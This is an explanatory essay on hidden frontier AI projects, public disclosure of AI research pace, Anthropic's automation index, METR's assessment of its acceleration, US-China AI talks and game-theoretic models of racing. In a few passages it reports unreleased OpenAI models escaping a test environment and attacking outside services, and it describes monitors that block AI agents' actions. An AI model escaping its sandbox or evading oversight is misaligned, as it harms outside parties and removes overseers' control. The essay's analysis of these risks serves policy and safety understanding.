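# Secret AI projects and public disclosure of the pace of AI development: detection, deterrence and international trust

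## Why hidden AI projects matter to rival governments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. In late 2026 these are large models that write software, work on scientific problems and carry out tasks lasting hours with little human direction. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and both governments regard the technology as a source of national power. Each government wants to know how far the other country has progressed, and must allow for work it cannot see.

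A secret project is an effort to build frontier AI whose existence its sponsors hide from other states. A government that suspects a rival of running one has a reason to speed up its own work and to distrust any agreement to slow down. One proposed remedy is pace disclosure, in which developers publish information on how fast their AI systems or AI research are advancing. The hope is that this will reassure rivals, so that they think it less likely that the other side is racing or cheating.

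### What a frontier AI project needs

A developer trains a model by passing very large amounts of data through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and changing those numbers step by step until the output improves. The final numbers are the model's weights. They are the product of almost all the money spent on training, yet they can be stored in a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, warns in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that theft of weights or algorithms would worsen the race by letting more actors compete at the frontier.

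Training an AI model requires chips, electricity, researchers, algorithms and data, and chips come first in most accounts. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, puts the computing used for the largest current models at more than ten billion times that of the largest models of 2010. It roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI.

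Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A thousand chips half as fast count as 500 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough, because chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ in memory and in how well they work together in large groups, but it lets analysts compare, say, a Chinese stock of chips with an American one.

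An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before any cooling. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian disagrees with the many people in Washington who consider this an advantage in AI, arguing that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks.

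The number of researchers can be fairly small. According to Qian, DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models alarmed American observers in early 2025, ended that year with a twentieth of the headcount of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Developers all get most of their data for the first stage of training from the public internet. The later stages need specialised data, and their share of computing at OpenAI and Anthropic combined rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026, according to an estimate Qian cites.

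Algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capability, are the hardest input for an outsider to measure. In autumn 2024 developers found that a model does much better on difficult problems when it can use more computing power to reason before it answers. Pruet and colleagues describe the jump in performance as immediate. A government that had counted every chip its rival owned would not have detected such a discovery.

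Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in making this claim. But Qian, who thinks American fears of China's progress are overblown, also treats chips as the binding constraint.

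### How a small lead could grow

The worry is that a lead of a few months could grow through automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government and academia. The paper divides AI research roughly between engineers and scientists. Engineers write code, run experiments and fix what breaks, and AI systems already help a great deal with this. Scientists choose hypotheses, design experiments and decide how to allocate computing power.

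Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another when its AI systems become good enough to triple the speed of its research. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has done work that would have taken eighteen months at the old pace. Its lead, measured in work done, has tripled, although the follower is still only six months behind. If each improvement also speeds up the next, the lead keeps growing. Pruet and colleagues cite widely read essays, including *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, that examine how even a small initial lead could become decisive in this way.

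But bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up a project. If AI systems do 80 percent of the work ten times faster and people do the remaining 20 percent at the old speed, the project as a whole runs only about 3.6 times faster. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives an example from the company, where human review became the new bottleneck once AI systems were writing most of the code.

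The evidence on whether compounding has begun is mixed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it has. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build its successors. But according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank), independent measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP adds that full automation might only sustain the present trend. More data may not settle the question, because the experts at the workshop started from different assumptions about how AI research works and, as Toner and colleagues note, could interpret the same new figures differently. A defence ministry will be afraid if it thinks a rival's hidden lead might compound, even if the question remains unsettled.

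### The security dilemma

Political scientists described the underlying problem long before AI. A state arms because it fears a neighbour. The neighbour cannot be sure the arms are for defence, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Both end up spending more without becoming safer. John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones.

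Frontier AI closely fits that last condition. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that traditional arms control suits AI poorly. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so a monitor would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes.

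Statements from both sides show the dilemma. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei warned that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. In November 2026 he repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' report on his legislative proposals, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). An official in Washington can read Zhipu's ambition as a reason to hurry, and an official in Beijing can read Amodei's warning the same way.

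An example shows when reassurance about a rival could help. Suppose a government values the outcomes at 10 if both sides hold back, 8 if it races while the rival holds back, 4 if both race, and −4 if it holds back while the rival races. Let *p* be its confidence that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*), and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.8. The government would race at 70 percent confidence but hold back at 90 percent, so better information about the rival could change its decision. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 12 instead of 8, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and no degree of confidence would lead the government to hold back.

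Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute draw a similar distinction in a model of a two-player race, summarised in The New Indian Express. Under conditions they label Trust, both players would rather pause but fear that the other will cheat, while under Preemption both race. Which is closer to reality depends partly on how large leaders think the prize is. Some have put it very high, including President Trump, who has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

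Leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI can also differ from what has been measured. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported ratings for March 2026 based on people's votes between models' answers. Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and that of the Chinese company Alibaba scored 1,449, which means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 58% of the time. Epoch AI's index of capabilities shows a clearer American lead. Yet Qian's impression, drawn from conversations and policy debates rather than a survey, was that evaluations consistently placing Chinese models behind had not reassured people in Washington, who wondered whether China held some "secret advantage" that the benchmarks missed. Disclosing the pace of AI development would have to address that fear.

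### Three kinds of secrecy

Talk of "secret AI" mixes up three situations.

A secret project is one that other states do not know exists. A ministry might fill an unmarked building with chips bought through front companies and staff it with researchers who have stopped publishing. Anthropic warns that a bad actor could use a coordinated slowdown "to jump ahead in secret", and it judges training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. Pace disclosure does not address such a project directly, because the people hiding it will not publish figures about it. An undeclared site run by a well-known company also counts as a secret project.

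Known developers can also hide their progress. Outsiders know that OpenAI and DeepSeek exist and roughly where they work, but not what their unreleased systems can do or how much those systems speed up research. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it. A much smaller surprise came in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Pace disclosure is directly relevant to this kind of secrecy because developers would publish the information that outsiders lack.

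In the remaining situation, a project is known but misstates its speed. A company might exaggerate to impress investors, or a government might have its companies understate their progress so that a rival relaxes. Honest figures can mislead too. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Disclosure alone cannot prevent misstatement, because the disclosure itself may be false. A state's claims also need to be verified by means that do not rely on its word. For companies, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each developer with access like that of an employee.

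### The argument for disclosure

People who call for disclosure do not all want it for the sake of foreign rivals. Toner and colleagues and IFP want developers to publish more about automated AI research largely so that policymakers can see what is coming. The idea that openness would also steady relations between states is closer to the view of Sarah Kreps, who locates the main danger in the long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and who suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be the more stable one. Her fellow contributor Miles Brundage thinks the speed is itself the danger. One can accept her point about transparency and still side with him about speed, and the case for pace disclosure as a brake on racing does roughly that. It rests on five premises:

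1. **The figures are accurate.** What developers publish tracks how fast their systems or their research are really advancing, without errors or deceit large enough to mislead.
2. **They cover all the work that matters.** No project missing from the figures is far enough along to change the picture.
3. **Rivals believe them.** The officials who decide how hard to race accept the figures and do not dismiss them as advertising or propaganda.
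4. **A reassured rival holds back.** It does not use the information, or the other side's restraint, for leapfrogging, which means overtaking the leader from behind, often before the leader notices.
5. **States outside the agreement do not fill the gap.** If the main powers slow down together, no state that has stayed out takes the lead or hosts the work they have given up.

If all five assumptions hold, publishing the pace of AI development should make governments less inclined to race, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about one in three. They are unlikely to be independent, however, because a rival that catches a developer in one false figure will also doubt that the figures cover everything.

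Governments need not rely on disclosure alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Such checks could support the premises about accuracy and belief without requiring either government to take a developer's word.

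## What developers disclose about their pace, and how governments have responded

Most of the detailed public figures on how fast research moves inside a frontier developer come from Anthropic. The company published one set in June 2026 and another in September. In November an outside group released its own estimate after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. The figures cover how much code AI systems write, how much of the research they lead and how fast the resulting models improve. A rival government mainly wants to know the last of these, which is the hardest to measure from outside.

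### What Anthropic published in June

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws its public evidence from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks two years later. Anthropic estimates that time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

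Benchmarks like this measure what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up its developer's research. Anthropic used its own records to examine that. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other software rather than from people. However, the share of code Claude writes does not measure how much faster the company's research is going.

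The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer looks more like one. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, assumes that coding used to take half of an engineer's time and that every change also needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and review. Even if coding took no time, the engineer could produce only twice as much code. On these assumptions, an eightfold rise means that the other work has become faster too, or that engineers now produce code nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic reports some code that nobody would have written otherwise, including over 800 fixes that Claude made to a class of errors in April 2026. The engineer in charge thought these would have taken a person four years. Such fixes are useful, but they can increase the amount of code merged without bringing the next model much closer. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree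 with his assumptions and his conclusion.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Two of the company's tests come closer to research. In one, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world gain in training speed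 and considers it useful for comparing models.

The other test measures judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. The best model won 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The sample favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher chose badly. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is therefore better evidence that the models are improving than that they have better judgement than researchers.

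### The September index

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype "R&D Automation Index", an attempt to put all of the company's research on one scale. It also gave figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. The scale comes from Epoch AI and has six levels, from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes levels 3 and 4, which matter most at present. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

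IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the index, explains how Anthropic built it. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude instance assigned the level. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

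The index rose sharply, from under 1 to 26 percent in six months, but it doesn't measure how much faster research became. If the 26 percent corresponded to time, and Claude's part now took no time while the rest went on at the old rate, research would run about 1.35 times faster. The gain could be much larger if AI also sped up the work in which it only collaborates, or smaller if people spent hours correcting the work Claude had led.

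The share of research that Claude leads would also be an awkward measure of a slowdown. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow frontier development, but a company could halve its research without changing that share. The computing figures have a similar weakness. In one week of July, about 6 percent of the computing used for AI research went to safety work, which shows how Anthropic divided its computing but not how much it had.

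The oversight figures do give outsiders an idea of scale. In August, about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes two of the index's main limits. No standard method exists for comparing companies, and having AI rate AI's work is risky. A sceptical official abroad would also point out that every input came from the company's own files.

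### Other developers

OpenAI has published less of this kind. In September 2026 it claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a few days, under human direction. OpenAI defined the milestone and also judged whether it had been met. Its next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards one. Rivals can learn from such milestones what the company is aiming for, but can't use them to track its pace from quarter to quarter.

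Chinese developers tend instead to release the weights of finished models with a technical report. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model put the final training run at about 2.8 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments, which would provide most of the evidence about pace. Anyone can download and test a released model without trusting the developer, which is an advantage over Anthropic's index. But a released model doesn't show what the developer has built since finishing it.

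### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's account of its own research more closely than anyone else has in public. Its first review, in May 2026, focused on the section about the dangers of automated research in a risk report Anthropic had published in February. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how they were framed. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

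Much of the evidence was not public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. Anthropic had shared some of this material with METR in other collaborations. Readers without that access could see that METR was unpersuaded, but could not determine whether METR or Anthropic was right.

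From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff had much wider access. They interviewed employees and saw data on training, how Anthropic allocated computing power and the scores of unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of those who worked on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

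The number comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help.

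METR says its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on them may be faster than progress on messier work. Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. If the normal rate were 20 percent higher than the one METR used, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6. But further automation could already be pushing the pace above METR's estimate.

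The assessment also gives a reason to be careful with staff surveys. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. If both numbers were right, most of the individual productivity gains did not translate into faster model development.

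*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It did not disclose how close the company was to that threshold. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

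The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Commentators also compared METR's estimate with the system cards, the safety documents that Anthropic issues with its models. One of them is thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, who recalls a figure of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimates do not all measure the same thing, since some concern research speed and others benchmark scores, but a rival would be likely to set them side by side:

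| Where the estimate appeared | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| Private version of the same report | Just under 2, possibly more |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from benchmark scores, November 2026 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November 2026 | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

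The figure went from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. The company had finished training three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump at Mythos. That would help reconcile METR's result with Epoch AI's independent measurements, which according to IFP showed no recent speed-up as of August. Observers who have access only to public models can therefore misjudge a developer's current pace even if their measurements are correct.

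### Redactions and embedded evaluators

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. It also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine the evidence.

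Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This worry is reasonable, but it limits what developers can disclose about their pace, because the evidence that would best persuade a rival that the figures are accurate may also help it catch up.

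METR's independence matters more when it is the only outsider to have seen the data. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research. Anthropic had its own interests at stake because it was preparing to sell shares to the public during the assessment. A finding that its research had doubled in speed could attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it is hard to guess whether the company would have wanted the figures to look higher or lower.

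Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations. It intends to give them about as much access to internal processes, systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like those in the September index. McCandlish says METR's review is separate from this programme but is a good illustration of why the company wants it. Embedded evaluators could notice a change within weeks and compare a public report with the private one before publication. How much this would reassure a foreign government depends on whether the evaluators may publish disagreements and evidence, or only verdicts. It also depends on who employs them, because Beijing has little reason to treat an American nonprofit as neutral.

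### Proposals and legal duties

The September index covers only some of what researchers have asked developers to measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose more than a dozen metrics and argue that none is reliable alone. Some measure the extent of automation, including the number of researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, and the share of the research budget spent on capital, such as computing, rather than on people. If spending on computing rose while the number of researchers fell and models kept improving, that would suggest AI was replacing human research. Other metrics measure how often AI systems subvert the controls on them, and whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up work on capabilities.

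Chan and colleagues also say that companies can most easily report headcount, the distribution of computing and the capital share, and that nonprofits can estimate some of these from public sources. For the more sensitive metrics, they suggest that governments build confidential reporting systems and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry.

Confidential reporting would help American officials decide when to regulate, but it would do little to reassure Chinese officials, who would see at most an industry total and could not tell whether one company had pulled far ahead. Toner and colleagues and IFP want more of this information made public, which would do more to reassure Chinese officials.

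Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish how fast their models or research are advancing. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but these summaries are not public. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on safety plans and incident reports.

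The European Union's AI Act comes slightly closer on inputs. It requires companies that provide general-purpose models to record the computing and time that went into training, and to give those records to the EU's AI Office on request. But these duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so a model that a developer keeps for its own research can fall largely outside them. METR's figures suggest that the acceleration is easiest to see in such models.

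The US federal government has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. Disclosing the pace of AI development is still voluntary in the United States, so a developer that stops publishing an inconvenient figure breaks no rule.

### The response in Washington and Beijing

Amodei's September essay called for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has objected on grounds of trust, claiming that nobody can verify Chinese commitments. Anthropic has similarly written that a pause would require each developer to be able to check that the others had really stopped, and that the means to do this do not yet exist. Anthropic and Sacks disagree about whether anyone should try to build them.

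The two governments also discussed AI in the same month, during trade consultations before Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". After the summit, the White House announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, which was to meet by November to discuss risks and benefits. The two sides also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

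In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the public still had not been told who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

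An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, for example if an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into computers in the other country. But it wouldn't show how fast either side's research was moving. An exchange of testing methods comes closer to pace disclosure, because governments that test models in the same way can compare results. However, they could share their methods without sharing any results.

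Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported the main result on AI the next day, saying that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The public accounts do not make clear whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue, exchanged any testing methods or began using the incident channel.

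Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety. But Trump also repeated that whoever wins the technology wins, and said he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said of the race, "We must stay ahead," and saw no conflict between staying ahead and the military agreement.

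The American government's actions in these weeks look more like racing. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent expected these limits to hold. At the end of September, days after that month's summit, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

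Neither step proves that disclosure failed. The chip rules followed a scandal at Nvidia, and a new military command takes longer to plan than the few weeks since Anthropic published its index. Reuters and The Epoch Times did not mention any developer's pace figures in their accounts of the Shenzhen summit, so the leaders may not have considered them. There is even less evidence from the Chinese side. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to build its own, which fits both a plan to race and a wish to stop depending on American suppliers.

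The year's most informative figure came from METR, which found that the developer whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown had roughly doubled its speed. An official in Beijing who completely believed the assessment would have had more reason to hurry.

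## What a disclosure shows about a project nobody has disclosed

METR's assessment covered one company, which had agreed to let METR in. An official in Beijing could believe every number in the assessment and still not know whether the United States had an undisclosed project. An American official reading DeepSeek's technical reports would have the same difficulty with China. Confirming that published figures are accurate is easier than confirming that they cover all the work that matters, because secret projects publish no figures.

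Unlike planes or missiles, AI also "escapes easy counting", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) put it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Each then has to decide whether it trusts the other enough to hold back, which depends partly on how much trust it requires.

### How confident a government needs to be

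Better information about a rival matters only to a government that would hold back if it trusted that rival. Game theorists call this situation an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. The example in the opening section, with its 80 percent threshold, was one. A simpler version gives a government these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
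|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

If the government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds, so the government will race if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is racing in secret.

As in the opening example, no reassurance will help if the reward for racing alone is high enough (here, 5 instead of 3). The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

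Fear can also prevent restraint between governments that both want it. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who almost certainly prefer that neither arms, but who would each arm if they expected the other to. There is also a small chance that a player will arm regardless. If a government sees a 10 percent chance that its rival will race regardless, and another 30 percent chance that it will race out of fear, the government is only 60 percent confident in the rival's restraint. With the payoffs above, it therefore races. Reassuring this government may require reassuring its rival as well.

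### Which game the AI race resembles

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Advocates of racing already believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the leader. A rival that expected permanent defeat might attack the leader's data centres before the leader finished the project. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own developers if they lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. A state that understood these dangers would race only if it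 expected its rival to race.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. When only one state races, their table lists 2 for the state that holds back and 0 for the racer. This contradicts their text, so they probably switched the two numbers by mistake. If the numbers are swapped back, holding back is the better choice for a state that is more than one-in-nine confident that the other will also hold back. This fits their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

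The low threshold depends on treating restraint against a racer as only slightly worse than a mutual race. A government that rated that outcome at −10, because the winner would dominate it permanently, would need 58 percent confidence. Katzke and Futerman think a mutual race is close to a disaster, and rating it lower would bring the threshold back down.

They also give an example in which the United States builds a superintelligence because it fears that China will. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it could reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, holding back would be safer.

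Advocates of racing usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma instead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would be very unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that if a rival built superintelligence in secret and kept it under control, the other side could not retaliate.

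The post replies that the type of game depends on the chance that the winner loses control of its system. Building alone is better than mutual restraint only if that chance is below a threshold, which is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equal in size. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, so Ash's fear cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

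But his fear does raise the confidence that a government needs before holding back. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The post's model implies that a government should hold back if it is at least 44 percent confident when losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, and at least 71 percent confident when losing is five times as bad. The possibility of a secret project can therefore prevent restraint even when both sides would prefer it, and the post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

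In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to finish first and collect the larger prize, but acceleration by either one imposes the same loss on both. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared loss, but mutual restraint becomes stable if the loss is larger. In that case, it follows from their payoffs that the confidence each country needs in the other's restraint is the gain divided by the loss. A gain of 2 and a loss of 3 give two thirds, as in the table above, while a gain of 2 and a loss of 10 give one fifth.

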